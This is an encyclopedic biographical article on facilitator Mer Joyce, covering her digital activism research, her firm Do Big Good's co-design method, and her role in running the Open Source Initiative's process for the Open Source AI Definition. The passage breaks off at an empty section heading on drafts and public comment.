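# Mer Joyce: from digital activism to facilitating the Open Source AI Definition

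## Education and work in digital activism

Mer Joyce (her first name is pronounced "mair") is an American facilitator, someone who designs and runs a group's decision process without being its subject expert. She founded Do Big Good, a consulting firm in Seattle, and is best known for running the public process that produced the Open Source AI Definition. Open source software is software whose code anyone may use, study, modify and share. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition for software and approves licences under it, hired Joyce in 2023 to help it develop a similar definition for artificial intelligence. The OSI released version 1.0 in October 2024, setting out what an AI system must provide to count as open source. Joyce used co-design, which means solving a problem with the people it affects by sharing knowledge and decision-making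 power with them.

Mer Joyce's earlier career was in digital activism, which she defined as the use of digital technology in campaigns for social and political change. She published as Mary Joyce until at least 2014. Both names refer to the same person. Bellevue Chamber's *Mer Joyce*, a business-directory biography of the founder of Do Big Good, lists the same post on Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, the same book and the same National Science Foundation fellowship as the older biographies of Mary Joyce.

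### From Morocco to the Obama campaign

Joyce studied history and Africana studies as an undergraduate at Vassar College in New York State and at the University of Ghana, graduating from Vassar in 2004. A Fulbright fellowship, a US government grant for study abroad, then took her to Morocco to work with grassroots political organisations. She had no background in computing. In a 2010 interview for Carnegie Council's *Ethics in Business*, she explained how the year changed her direction. The Bush administration was paying American institutions to promote democracy abroad, but Joyce thought the local groups understood their own context better and were far more committed, since they would keep working after the grant money ended. However, they lacked funds. Blogs and wikis were just becoming available, and she started to wonder whether such tools could make a poor organisation more effective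 without a bigger budget.

Demologue, her first website, was meant to give those groups resources on digital activism. Through it she co-wrote a free guide to election blogging and co-founded what she called Morocco's first citizen journalism site. According to Global Voices' *Mary Joyce*, she ran Demologue from 2005 to 2007 while living in Morocco and Chile, but her *Personal Statement* puts its founding in 2006. Most of the figures for her early organisations are self-reported and come from that statement, which she wrote in late 2012 to apply for a research fellowship.

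In 2007, Joyce co-founded a larger project, DigiActive, with a Moroccan activist. By her count, it had 43 volunteers from 17 countries, published more than 300 blog posts on successful campaigns and five papers by young scholars, and trained over seventy activists in Morocco, India and the Philippines, all for less than $10,000. It also published a guide to Facebook activism in July 2008 and one to Twitter activism in April 2009. Nobody seems to have checked whether these guides helped any campaign, and Joyce came to think that collecting individual cases was not giving her the insight she needed.

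Joyce deliberately kept her organisations' costs low. In mesh conference's *Spotlight* (2011), a speaker profile, she said they did without offices, fundraising or legal incorporation. Volunteers in different countries worked together through free online tools, and she compared the arrangement to pitching a tent because it was easy to put up and take down.

In September 2007 Joyce entered the two-year Master in Public Policy programme at the Harvard Kennedy School. She also became a research assistant on the Internet and Democracy Project at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society. There she wrote a paper about OhmyNews, a citizen journalism site, and the 2002 South Korean presidential election, which the center published that December. In February 2008 she organised a conference in Istanbul for the project, with over 40 activists and experts from 16 countries. She called it the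 first international conference on digital activism.

She left Harvard after one year of the two, so the Kennedy School in her biographies stands for a year of study and no degree. Her statement has two reasons for this. The Obama campaign offered her a job, and she had decided that she wanted a more theoretical and academic setting than a professional master's programme. (The second reason also suited an application for a research fellowship, though she did go on to a research degree.)

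She had joined the campaign as an intern on the day Obama secured the Democratic nomination, and it then hired her for the general election as New Media Operations Manager. She describes the job as helping to manage an 80-person department at the Chicago headquarters, a narrower role than running the campaign's digital side, as the title can suggest. The campaign's use of measurement impressed her. Staff used heat maps to see where visitors clicked on the website, moved the donation button accordingly, and ran experiments to find out which colours and wordings worked better.

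### Strategy before tools

After the election, Joyce worked as a trainer and speaker. She taught activists to plan by starting with the audience, then the action, the message, and finally the medium. She told the Carnegie Council interviewer that most people did this backwards because advertising and the press had taught them a lot about products such as Twitter and the iPhone but very little about how to bring about change from outside an institution.

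Joyce put the medium last because a useful medium is one that the activists can get into and that the target pays attention to, and these are often different media. In many countries everyone watches the evening news, but its owners won't cover human rights. Facebook is open to anyone with an internet connection, but a minister who never looks at it will not notice a campaign there. Young activists tended to start a Facebook group because it was what they knew.

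A common complaint at the time was that online activism consisted of people who clicked "join" and did nothing more. Joyce saw joining as a first step rather than an achievement. It identified someone as a supporter, whom the organiser could then ask to sign up to an email list, later to come to an event, and perhaps eventually to organise one. She expected fewer people to take each further step. On this view, a group of 200 inactive members has some value, but only as the start of a campaign.

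### *Digital Activism Decoded*

*Digital Activism Decoded* (Joyce, 2010) collects essays by other researchers and practitioners, with a preface, introduction and conclusion by Joyce. She presented it as the first book explicitly about digital activism, but admitted that "Beginning to Decode Digital Activism" would have been a more accurate title.

In part of the preface, Joyce works out a definition. She wanted a term that covered every relevant practice and nothing else. She rejected "cyber-activism" because it left out mobile phones and files passed around on thumb drives, and "e-activism" because it was broad enough to include electronic megaphones. She chose "digital activism" because it fit the practices she wanted to describe, which were campaigns that use the digital network, with its speed, scale and low cost. The glossary, which she compiled with the journalist Talia Whyte, briefly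 defines open source as a way of producing software whose source code anyone can examine or improve.

In her introduction, Joyce argues that people understood digital activism through stories, such as the Iranian protest videos on YouTube or Obama's social network. She considered stories poor evidence because people can find an anecdote for or against almost any view of digital activism. Studying particular applications was no better, because they change constantly, become popular through hype as much as usefulness, and have effects that depend on who can afford a connection, who feels entitled to use it and what the government permits. One essay in the book describes a school in Uganda where boys ran to the computer room and took all the machines, while the girls, who were expected to be ladylike, walked and found no seats. Joyce thought researchers should instead study large numbers of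 digital actions together and test the theories that case studies had suggested.

She sorted opinions into three camps. Optimists such as the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler thought networks would let citizens act outside the old hierarchies. Pessimists such as the journalist Evgeny Morozov pointed out that the same networks help repressive governments watch and punish activists. The third camp, the "persistents", thought the technology would change little.

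The persistents' case is probably the most awkward for someone in Joyce's line of work. One of its proponents was Marshall Ganz, an architect of the Obama campaign's grassroots organising. As Joyce set it out, activists could already do offline everything they do online, only more slowly or at greater cost. An e-petition is still a petition, and a house party could do the job of a Facebook group. The persistents also held that political power sits in offline institutions, so a campaign has to leave the internet at some point to win anything. In their view, digital tools might improve campaigns by making them bigger, cheaper and faster, but would not make them fundamentally different.

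Joyce conceded much of this. In *Digital Activism*, a March 2010 interview with ReadWriteWeb, she discussed the famous cases of the protests after the 2009 elections in Iran and Moldova and the 2008 general strike in Egypt. She observed that in each one the activists had brought people out but failed to get what they demanded. Some enthusiasts wanted to count the mobilisation itself as success, but Joyce sided with the sceptics. The clear wins she could name were small, such as bloggers getting a company to withdraw an offensive advertisement.

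In the book's conclusion, Joyce explained the poor record by distinguishing tactical knowledge (how to use a given tool in a given setting) from strategic knowledge, which holds across settings. Activists had plenty of tactical knowledge, but it went out of date quickly. The methods that drew people to Egypt's April 6 strike in 2008 failed to do so on the same date a year later. Activists borrowed their strategy from community organising, public relations and the theory of nonviolent resistance, which all developed when reaching a mass audience required a broadcaster. As a result, they used new tools to recreate the march and the mass mailing. If she was right, the weak results up to then do not show that the network makes no difference, because hardly anyone had yet campaigned in a way designed for it.

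This reply is reasonable, but in 2010 it was hard to refute because anyone could blame a failed campaign on bad strategy. Joyce herself stated it conditionally. To test it, she needed a way to compare many campaigns, including failed ones.

### The Global Digital Activism Data Set

The Meta-Activism Project, which Joyce launched in March 2010, was supposed to provide this. She described it as a think tank, though it was again a network of volunteers. According to SourceWatch's *Meta-Activism Project*, it accepted no money from any government. Its first work was the Global Digital Activism Data Set, a public list of cases formatted for computer analysis. The list had reached 500 cases when Waging Nonviolence published *Do you have any stories of digital activism to share?*, an appeal to readers for more. By late 2012 Joyce put it at over 1,200 cases from 144 countries, dating from 1982 to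 2011, with coders from the Berkman Center, Columbia University and Mills College helping the volunteers.

Volunteers found cases in journal articles and on websites that documented digital activism. In *Global Digital Activism Data Set, 2013*, the version deposited in a research archive, Joyce, Rosas and Howard (2013) required each case to be either a campaign with at least one digital tactic or a piece of online discourse aimed at social or political change. A reliable third party had to have described the case, and citizens or a civil society group, rather than a government or company, had to have started it.

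Participedia's *The Digital Activism Research Project* (2012) describes how coders then turned each story into data. A new coder worked through a training presentation, received a set of cases, and filled in an online form using a codebook. The codebook's six parts covered the case record, dates, actors, geography, applications and strategy, and every possible answer had its own code. Coders recorded what the activists had used each application for, such as mobilising people, moving money or evading surveillance, and whether the initiators had achieved their objectives. Joyce used a similar list of functions in her teaching. In a 2011 webinar on the Egyptian uprising, which Eric Stoner introduced on the Waging Nonviolence site, she named seven things activists can do with digital tools: document, co-create, mobilise, broadcast, synthesise, protect and transfer resources.

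The Carnegie Council interviewer had asked Joyce in 2010 how she would keep such a data set objective. She accepted that the choice of variables could introduce bias, and replied that the data would be open for anyone to use for any purpose. Open data helps counter biased analysis but does much less about bias in the selection of cases, which turned out to be the bigger problem.

### The University of Washington project

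In September 2012 Joyce entered a combined master's and doctoral programme in communication at the University of Washington. Her adviser was Philip Howard, a professor who had already praised the Meta-Activism Project to GeekWire. Together they set up the Digital Activism Research Project to continue work on the data set. The new project's funders included the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress finances, so it did not keep the Meta-Activism Project's restriction on government money.

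Her biographies are imprecise about the National Science Foundation's role in the data set. The foundation awarded her a Graduate Research Fellowship, which supports students, and SourceWatch's *Mary Joyce* dates the award to 2013. The Bellevue Chamber biography says she managed the creation of the data set as a fellow of the foundation, but the data set was already three years old by 2013, so that description fits only its second version.

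The team started again with stricter rules for that version. In her thesis, *Activism Success*, Joyce (2014) reported that she reviewed 12,961 articles from six websites and the news database Lexis-Nexis, and kept 426 campaigns in 100 countries that began between 2010 and 2012. The archive now holds these alongside 1,179 cases from the first round.

The project published its main report in November 2013, under the names of Howard, Joyce and Frank Edwards, a doctoral student in sociology. In a University of Washington news release Howard called it the largest investigation of digital activism anyone had undertaken. Forty student analysts had worked on it, starting from just under 2,000 cases and ending with between 400 and 500 well-verified ones. (The release has these coming from about 150 countries, which looks like the figure for the whole archive.) The findings were:

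- Hacking and similar disruption appeared in 2 or 3 percent of cases. Nearly all the rest were ordinary people with a modest policy aim.
- Campaigns against governments succeeded more often than campaigns against businesses.
- No single tool had a clear relationship with success, though campaigns that used several tools did better. The Washington Times (2013) quoted the report's line that there is no "killer app".
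- Digital tools worked best together with protest in the street. According to The Change Agency's *Digital activism and nonviolent conflict (research report)*, groups seeking a change in government or its policy had succeeded with modest street protests and a few digital tools, whatever the type of regime.

The third finding supports Joyce's earlier advice to activists to choose the medium last. The fourth partly supports both Joyce and the persistents, with whom she disagreed, because digital tools helped campaigns that also used traditional methods.

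Howard wrote in *Digital Activism and Non Violent Conflict* (2013), a blog post for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, that the team had ensured a truly global sample and had studied failures as well as successes. Joyce was more guarded a few months later. She could not draw a random sample because nobody knows how many digital campaigns there are in the world. She had picked articles for their relevance instead, and she wrote that the data therefore could not support statistical conclusions about campaigns in general. She admitted a second bias in how she chose sources on campaign outcomes. The first article on a campaign rarely covered how it ended, so she had searched Google for another and chosen the clearest, and a different researcher would probably have chosen differently. All the assigned sources were in English.

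The gap between governments and businesses was therefore found only among campaigns written up in English in a handful of places. It may hold more widely, but this data set can't establish that. The definition of a case probably also partly explains the low figure for hacking. The second version included only organised public efforts that sought to engage citizens as participants, which would exclude a covert break-in by a few people.

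### Measuring success

Joyce's thesis returned to the question of what should count as success, which she had raised in 2010. She argued that success has two parts, whether a campaign achieved its goal and whether anyone was better off as a result, and that a campaign can achieve one without the other. Activists may win a new law that does nothing for the people it was meant to help, or lose a vote but gain allies who win the next one. Calling either outcome a success or a failure would be misleading, so she proposed measuring the two parts separately and tested a measure of whether campaigns achieved their goals.

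She drew 100 campaigns at random from the 426 and sorted them by whether they had achieved their main goal fully, partly or not at all. To check that different people would apply the categories the same way, she and Jonathan Lam, a graduate student in sociology, coded 27 cases independently. They agreed on 81.5 percent of them. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when coders agree perfectly, was 0.732, which she considered acceptable.

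| Outcome | Share of 100 campaigns |
|---|---|
| Goal fully achieved | 36% |
| Goal partly achieved | 25% |
| Goal not achieved | 33% |
| Not enough information | 6% |

These percentages are much more favorable than her remark four years earlier that few cases of digital activism were actual successes. The difference is partly in what she counted. The earlier remark was mostly about attempts to overturn elections, while the data set includes many smaller demands, even the reversal of a bank fee. The coding rules also explain some of the difference. When coders had no direct evidence of the outcome, they could count a target's promise to act within a year, or with no date at all, as full achievement. The data set also left out protests that proposed no remedy, and Joyce suspected that activists with unclear goals were less skilled and less likely to win. She presented the percentages to show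 that the measure could be used to distinguish outcomes, not as representative figures.

She was still dissatisfied, because "partly achieved" covered both a shipment of Monsanto seeds to Haiti, of which 100 of the planned 475 tons arrived, and a South Korean military base, where protest had probably delayed construction but builders were by then at work. In her conclusion she doubted that coding online news reports was the best way to measure success, and suggested legislative records, opinion polls and activists' own reports as alternatives. She also thought some disagreement would remain whatever the method, because the people in a campaign differ over which goal mattered and whether what they got was worth what it took to get it.

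The University of Washington accepted Joyce's thesis for a Master of Arts in communication in 2014. The university had called her a doctoral student in a 2013 news release, which fits the combined programme she had entered, but her later Bellevue Chamber biography does not mention a doctorate.

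## Do Big Good and its method of making decisions

Joyce's firm, Do Big Good, designs and runs group decision-making for public bodies, non-profits and companies. Its founding date is not public, but it was operating by April 2022. Five people, including Joyce, worked on its main project that year.

The firm has described its business in several ways. Civic Tech Field Guide's *DoBigGood*, a directory entry, describes it as an "impact planning and measurement firm" that helps clients get the most out of their social change work. This description is undated but probably the oldest, because it is close to the subject of Joyce's 2014 thesis on measuring success. By spring 2022 the emphasis had moved from measuring results to reaching decisions. The Bellevue Chamber biography says the firm helps clients make "inclusive decisions" with their stakeholders, the people a decision affects. Joyce was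 using that phrase in late April 2022, and by 5 May the firm was saying it used co-design. Because these dates are so close, "inclusive decisions" seems to name the firm's aim and "co-design" its method, rather than two successive lines of business.

The label kept changing after that. Joyce's speaker biography for the All Things Open conference described Do Big Good as a "human-centered design firm" in 2023 and a "participatory design firm" in 2024. The glossary in *Reimagining Access* (2022), a Do Big Good project report, distinguishes these terms by who holds power, meaning control over outcomes. In human-centred design, the designer learns from the people affected but can keep creative control. Participatory design invites them into the process without treating their participation as essential. Only co-design requires the designer to share power. Four months before the report, the firm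 had treated "participatory design" as another name for co-design. By the glossary's definitions, Do Big Good sometimes advertised less power-sharing than it offered, though Joyce may just have been choosing whichever phrase a given audience would recognise.

### How co-design differs from ordinary consulting

In Do Big Good's *Co-Design Fact Sheet* (2022), a short handout for clients, the firm contrasts itself with other consultants on three points.

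First, Do Big Good tells clients, who normally expect the consultant to be the only expert, that they and their stakeholders are the experts. It describes its own job as collecting and synthesising what they already know. Joyce had thought much the same about the local groups she worked with in Morocco.

Do Big Good also expects clients to keep contributing through meetings and shared documents, whereas an ordinary consultant takes instructions and goes away to carry them out. It expects the plan to change and asks clients to speak up when something isn't working. The firm says other consultants write a plan at the start and follow it even when a change would obviously help.

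The contrast with "other consultants" is somewhat exaggerated, since many of them also interview stakeholders and revise their plans. The commitment to share power is more unusual, but the handout is vague about it. Do Big Good offers to help clients make critical decisions "with their stakeholders" without specifying who prevails if the two disagree. Whoever does the synthesis, turning a wall of sticky notes into a dozen recommendations, also has a lot of influence over what those recommendations are.

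### Fixed, flexible and formable decisions

Joyce was more specific about power in a podcast interview a week earlier. According to the show notes for Messaging on Mission's *Inclusive Decisions from Inclusive Conversations* (2022), she sorted decisions into three types by how much stakeholders can still affect them:

- **Fixed:** the organiser has already decided, and stakeholders cannot change the result.
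- **Flexible:** the organiser has a decision or draft, but will alter it in response to what stakeholders want.
- **Formable:** nothing exists yet, and the organiser and stakeholders have to create it together.

Suppose a city is planning a health clinic. It has already bought the site with a grant that it can't spend anywhere else, so the location is fixed. It has drafted opening hours of nine to five on weekdays but is willing to change them, so the hours are flexible. It has no plan for looking after patients who don't speak English and wants residents to help devise one, so that decision is formable.

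The city should tell residents all this before the first meeting. Otherwise they may spend the evening arguing about the location and leave thinking the city ignored them. If the types are clear, residents can discuss the hours and the language services, where their input might make a difference.

Joyce attached several conditions to the scheme. One was that participants need the power to change the outcome through what they say. If the city would keep its nine-to-five schedule no matter what people on day shifts told it, the hours are fixed, and calling them flexible is misleading. Another was to report back, so that participants can see what their input changed and, where it changed nothing, why. The city might write to everyone who came and explain that it had added two evening openings but couldn't staff Saturdays.

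She also said that inclusion is about "voices, not faces". A city could invite one Vietnamese speaker to the planning meeting and photograph her at the table without learning what she thinks. People attending for the first time may not trust the organiser enough to give their real opinion. Joyce's answer was to be open about motives and start building relationships well before there is anything to decide.

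The scheme is useful mainly because it makes an organiser admit what is not up for discussion. An obvious weakness is that the organiser decides which matters are fixed. A city that wanted to avoid an argument could tell residents openly that every contentious matter was fixed and consult them only on minor details, while sharing almost no power.

### Reimagining Access

The fullest record of the firm's method comes from Reimagining Access, a project it ran from May to September 2022 for the Washington State Health Care Authority, which administers the state's Medicaid programme. Fewer young people were entering treatment for drug and alcohol problems, although the need seemed to be growing. The Authority wanted recommendations from young people and the adults who supported them.

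Do Big Good worked with 60 people aged 13 to 24. Of these, 51 had sought or received treatment in the state, and the other nine knew people who had. It also worked with 28 adults, mostly treatment providers and staff of youth organisations. It offered participants $75 a session.

The firm looked for young people who suffered most under the existing system, would gain most from a better one, and had the fewest alternatives to it. This led it to residential treatment centres and drop-in centres for homeless youth. Of the 60 young people, 42 percent were LGBTQ+, 42 percent had low incomes and 22 percent were Black. The firm admitted that it had been less successful at recruiting 13- to 15-year-olds and rural youth, who made up 8 percent of participants compared with 19 percent of the state's population.

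There is a good case for asking the people with most at stake, and the firm was not trying to draw a representative sample. But the Authority was worried about people who never got into treatment, and a treatment centre is a poor place to find them. The drop-in centres probably only partly made up for this.

The organisers had intended to hold the youth sessions online or by phone, according to The Athena Forum's recruitment notice, *Reimagining access*, but the plan changed almost immediately. Recruitment took three times as long as expected, and over the whole project only three young people took part in an online session. The firm turned the first session into phone interviews and then travelled to places where young people already met.

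Adults and young people met separately through five rounds:

1. **Project input.** Seven young people and twelve adults commented on the project itself. The young people wanted one-on-one interviews to be available throughout, and the firm agreed.
2. **Experiences.** Fourteen teenagers in an outpatient programme drew timelines of their own treatment.
3. **Recurring problems.** Thirteen clients of an organisation for homeless youth discussed the obstacles that earlier participants had described.
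4. **Solutions.** Twelve patients at a residential centre in Bellingham received a list of problems with no solutions attached, wrote their own, and put stickers on the ones they most wanted. The firm then asked adults to turn these ideas into formal proposals, but only six came and they produced few.
5. **Recommendations.** Twenty-six young people voted on the solutions and proposals from the earlier rounds.

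A consultant working from the literature would probably have missed some of the answers. Adults had firm ideas about who could support a young person whose parents couldn't, but the young people didn't much like any of their suggestions. In Bellingham, the most popular source of support was "your pets". Patients in some residential centres wanted staff searched on arrival because, they said, staff were bringing in vape pens and selling them or using them to keep patients calm. Instead of "clean to treat" rules, which refuse treatment to people who are still using drugs, they suggested admitting those people but keeping them apart from other patients during withdrawal.

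After the youth vote, the client's side intervened. A subgroup of the state's Children and Youth Behavioral Health Work Group told Do Big Good that the solutions were broader than the subgroup had expected. The firm narrowed its recommendations to entry into treatment and put the rest in a separate section on concerns "beyond access". That section included sober housing, which had won the vote at a Seattle drop-in centre, and the searches of staff. The firm showed the new outline to adults at their last session, but the young people's last session had already taken place.

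In the terms Joyce had used that April, the scope was fixed by the state's request for proposals, which covered identifying, referring and admitting patients. The young people worked as though it were formable. They had some reason to, because the firm describes co-design as a process in which the people affected help define the problem. They took "access" to include being safe in treatment and having somewhere to live afterwards. It would have been better to settle with the state at the outset whether they could interpret it that broadly.

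Amanda Lewis, the Authority official who wrote the report's closing pages, described the wider scope as something the project had learned from young adults. She proposed that future rounds take one topic at a time, for six months each. The May issue of the Washington State LGBTQ Commission's newsletter, *Connect with the Commission* (2022), had carried the Authority's announcement that the young people's recommendations would go into a state strategic plan on behavioural health. That plan became the Washington State Health Care Authority's *Washington Thriving*, whose deadline the legislature extended in 2024. The announcement is evidence of what the state intended in 2022, but it doesn't establish that the plan included any particular recommendation.

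### Who controls the process

The main objection to co-design is that the organiser still picks the participants, the questions and the rule for combining the answers. Someone who controls all three can often steer the result without overruling anybody, and the participants' involvement then makes the result look more legitimate than it is.

Reimagining Access gives this objection some support. Do Big Good decided whom to look for, and the Authority asked the firm to raise particular topics, including navigators (people who help families find treatment) and crisis response teams. The firm reported which request came first at particular sites but published no full tally of the final vote, so readers can't trace how 26 people's sticker votes became a list of recommendations.

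A practitioner can reply that every consultation has an organiser, who must choose whom to invite and what to ask. Co-design at least lets participants challenge those choices. The firm held its first round for that purpose, and the young people did get the interviews they asked for. Do Big Good also published its rule for choosing participants and the state subgroup's objection, and named the groups it had failed to reach. It kept the displaced proposals in the report, where the Authority could still act on them. A less open consultant could have dropped them without anyone outside noticing.

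This answer works fairly well for choices that belong to the facilitator, but much less well for those that belong to the client. Participants could change how they took part, but when they tried to change what the project was about, a state body had the final say. Publishing the disagreement has some value because outsiders can judge it, but it does not give participants the control over outcomes that the firm's own definition of power calls for. Almost all the evidence on both sides comes from Do Big Good's report on itself. An independent evaluator might have asked the 26 voters what they thought of the final list.

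### Other clients and later work

The firm's other work is harder to establish. TFiR's *Open Source Initiative (OSI) seeks to define open source in AI*, a written summary of a 2024 video interview, lists Joyce's experience as including education policy in Washington State and international work with the Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that promotes open data, but gives no project names, dates or results for either. The LGBTQ Commission was probably the state body that circulated the firm's fact sheet in 2022, but passing on a fact sheet and a call for participants would not make it a client.

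The Bellevue Chamber biography has a more impressive list of collaborators, including Microsoft, Google and the Open Government Partnership, an international body that works with governments on transparency. But the list covers Joyce's whole career and includes the Berkman Center, from her time at Harvard, so these collaborators were not necessarily clients of Do Big Good.

By 2023 Joyce was applying co-design to the Open Source AI Definition, whose stakeholders were spread across the world and included some of the largest technology companies. Little about her work since 2024 is public. The Civic Tech Field Guide entry, last modified in March 2026, lists Do Big Good as active but includes no current project.

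## How the Open Source Initiative hired Joyce and what she ran

### Why the OSI wanted a definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began studying AI in 2022, more than a year before it hired Joyce. Stefano Maffulli, its executive director since 2021, had proposed the subject. He and a very small staff started by interviewing lawyers, ethicists and engineers for a podcast called *Deep Dive: AI*. In the OSI's *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*, he admitted that they hadn't known much about AI at the time.

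They soon found that the software definition didn't fit AI models. It requires a developer to release the source code, the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. An AI model has no single equivalent. Most of its behaviour comes from its parameters, the numbers a developer gets by running training code on a large amount of data. Someone who wants to change the model might need the parameters, the code, the data or all three.

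Companies were calling their AI models open source anyway. Maffulli's main example, in All Things Open's *For the good of us all*, was Meta, which had called LLaMA and Llama 2 open source although their licences restricted what people could do with them. The European Union was also preparing an AI Act with exemptions for open source. Cailean Osborne, an Oxford researcher who volunteered in the OSI's process, pointed out in the Open Source Initiative's *Cailean Osborne* that nobody could apply those exemptions properly without knowing which models were open source.

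The Open Source Initiative (OSI) first considered a slow consultation ending in 2025, like the one that produced version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a widely used software licence. According to the OSI's report on the process, its partners all thought this would take too long. By then the term "open source AI" might have lost any clear meaning, or EU regulators might have written their own definition. The OSI decided to finish by October 2024.

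### The hiring

The OSI had two full-time staff at the start of 2023 and wanted to consult people all over the world. Maffulli believed that lone authors had written the older definitions of free software and open source while few people were watching. Legislators and millions of users already cared about AI, so he wanted a large group to write the definition of open source AI. Joyce's firm offered co-design, which suited that aim.

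The Open Source Initiative (OSI) hired Do Big Good in the autumn of 2023. Joyce had started by mid-October, when the OSI launched the public process at the All Things Open conference in Raleigh, North Carolina. The OSI's profile of Joyce describes her as an independent consultant. In November 2024 she told the trade publication Capacity Media, in remarks the OSI reposted, that she got involved in open source AI "by being asked to lead" the co-design work.

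How the OSI chose Joyce is not public. There is no sign of a tender or of other candidates, and the hiring does not appear in the board minutes that the Open Source Initiative (2023) published for September, October and November. Maffulli may have been free to hire consultants without a board vote.

Her fee isn't public either, but judging by the OSI's tax returns, it presumably paid Do Big Good no more than $100,000 in either 2023 or 2024. American non-profits have to name their highest-paid contractors in these returns if they paid them more than $100,000. Siviq's *Open Source Initiative*, a digest of the returns, lists no such contractor for 2023 and only one for 2024, a policy consultancy that received $114,600.

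The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American funder of science and technology, paid for some of the wider project. According to its *Open Source Initiative* (2024), it gave $249,150 towards a definition with support from diverse stakeholders, and the OSI used the grant for global outreach. The grant dates from 2024, so it doesn't show who paid for Joyce's first months. Corporate or other sponsors may have paid for them, since some had told the OSI by September 2023 that they would give extra money for its AI work.

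### Who decided what

*OSI at PyCon US*, the Open Source Initiative's report on a May 2024 workshop, names Joyce and Maffulli as joint leaders of the process. Joyce designed the steps, recruited volunteers, ran sessions and reported the results. Maffulli had started the project, raised money for it, briefed the board and defended the drafts in public.

The board set the conditions and had the final decision. In June 2024 it passed a motion telling the staff and its AI committee to produce a definition by its October meeting. The text needed support from people who deploy AI, people who use it and people affected by its decisions, and some real systems had to meet it. Minutes from the Open Source Initiative (2024) record that directors Josh Berkus and Aeva Black opposed the motion and Pamela Chestek abstained, but not their reasons.

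On 27 October, in Raleigh, the nine directors present adopted version 1.0 without opposition. Chestek voted for it. Berkus was absent and Black had apparently left the board, so neither of the two opponents from June took part. The Open Source Initiative (2024) minutes list only one guest, Maffulli. The board thanked him and Joyce, neither of whom had a vote.

The board was less clearly separated from the volunteers. Justin Colannino, a board member who worked at Microsoft, sat on one of the four working groups, presented a late draft with Maffulli, and then voted to adopt the final text.

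### The workshops and the four freedoms

Joyce's process began with the freedoms that an open source AI system should give people. At workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa in October and November 2023, participants adapted the Free Software Foundation's freedoms to use, study, modify and share a program for AI, with few changes. The freedom to study covers inspecting a system's components, and the freedom to modify includes changing its output. The participants' wording remained in version 1.0 of the definition.

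The OSI usually said there were five workshops. Its final report lists only these three for the work on the freedoms and places a fourth, in San Jose that December, in the next stage. An OSI email to the organisers of PyCon, a conference for Python programmers, lists five events with meetings or workshops, but two took place before the public process started. The figure of five may therefore include meetings that Joyce didn't run.

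Outsiders cannot check who edited the freedoms, because the OSI did not ask workshop participants to make their names and affiliations public. The OSI has since called this a lapse in transparency, and it published volunteers' names at every later stage.

### The working groups

People who couldn't travel complained that the workshops excluded them, and the OSI moved the next stage online. In January and February 2024, Joyce convened four working groups, each on a system that its makers described as open: the large language models Llama 2, BLOOM and Pythia, and the computer vision software library OpenCV. Members voted on which components people would need to use, study, modify and share the system. They worked from a list in the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, a scheme for grading how much of a model its developer has released. Joyce then converted the votes into recommendations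 using cut-offs she had devised.

Joyce and her colleague Kayla Cody-Lushuzi recruited some working group members through public calls and others by approaching organisations directly. One of these organisations was Women in Machine Learning and Data Science. Its programme lead in Accra, Rahmat Akintola, joined the OpenCV group and later presented the draft at a major African AI conference in Dakar. Over 50 percent of members were people of colour, 30 percent were Black, 75 percent were born outside the United States, and 25 percent were women, trans or nonbinary.

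These are averages over four rather different groups, as the OSI's final membership lists show:

| System | The OSI's description | Members | Members listed with an African country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Commercial, restrictive licence | 8 | 0 |
| BLOOM | Open science, restrictive licence | 8 | 3 |
| Pythia | Open science, permissive licence | 6 | 0 |
| OpenCV | Open source, outside generative AI | 10 | 6 |

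All nine members listed with an African country were in the BLOOM and OpenCV groups, and none were in the group on Llama 2, the only commercial system of the four. Half of the Pythia group came from EleutherAI, the organisation that built Pythia. The outreach brought in people a technical standards process would probably have missed, but it didn't spread them evenly across the groups.

### The choice of systems

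Joyce posted the recommendations on the OSI's public forum on 1 March. The discussion under *Report on working group recommendations* soon turned to the choice of systems. A participant posting as Aspie96 objected that Llama 2 and BLOOM had restrictive licences, while there was no working group for the French company Mistral, which had released models under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence. Aspie96 also thought the sample was too narrow because three of the four systems were language models and none were audio models. Another participant wondered whether the OSI was preparing to accept restrictively licensed systems.

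The OSI replied that it had picked the four for their variety. The groups were trying to find out which parts of a system people need, and each part's licence didn't matter for that purpose. The votes were similar for all four systems, so the OSI didn't expect to learn anything new from a fifth, and it had a release schedule to keep.

I think this would be a good reply if the groups had only been making a list of parts.

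A Llama model and a Mistral model have the same kinds of components, and one participant who wanted a wider sample later agreed that another language model would add nothing on that point. But the members also voted, and each group included people who had worked on its system. Because Llama 2 was chosen and Mistral was left out, two Meta employees had a say in what an open source system must release and nobody from Mistral did. Mistral would not have supplied a model that qualified, though. Joyce later classed its Mixtral model as not meeting the draft because the code for preparing its data was not available under an approved licence.

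### The checklist and the tests

After the vote, the groups looked for the licence or other legal document covering each required component. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Report of working group document review*, this work contributed to draft 0.0.7. It produced a checklist of 17 components, grouped under code, model and data information (a description of the training data). By the next draft, 11 were required and the rest were optional. A developer who released only the code for running a model would not meet the requirements, because the code for training it was also required.

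In May 2024 Joyce asked for volunteers to try the draft on more systems. For each component, a reviewer had to find the relevant document, link to it in a public spreadsheet, and judge whether it granted the four freedoms. Unlike the earlier groups, most of the new reviewers did not have the systems' creators to help them, and they got stuck. Amanda Casari of Google, who reviewed the language model OLMo with a colleague, reported that there was no single place to find a system's parts and their licences. She also felt unequipped to judge licences for anything other than software.

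Joyce set out these problems candidly in the Open Source Initiative's *Initial Report on Definition Validation* and asked creators to fill in the gaps. She later told the forum that without them the reviewers hadn't got much further. The OSI nevertheless published results:

- **Passed:** Pythia, OLMo, T5, and LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder.
- **Would pass with a different licence:** BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon.
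- **Failed:** Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral.

The failing results are more reliable than the passing ones, because one missing component was enough to fail a system, while reviewers had to find every component to pass one. Most volunteers never finished their reviews, and LLM360 certified its own models. The reviewers used drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8 rather than the final text. OpenCV, one of the original four systems, has no published result. The OSI concluded that it should keep approving licences and not try to certify individual AI systems.

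### Drafts and public comment

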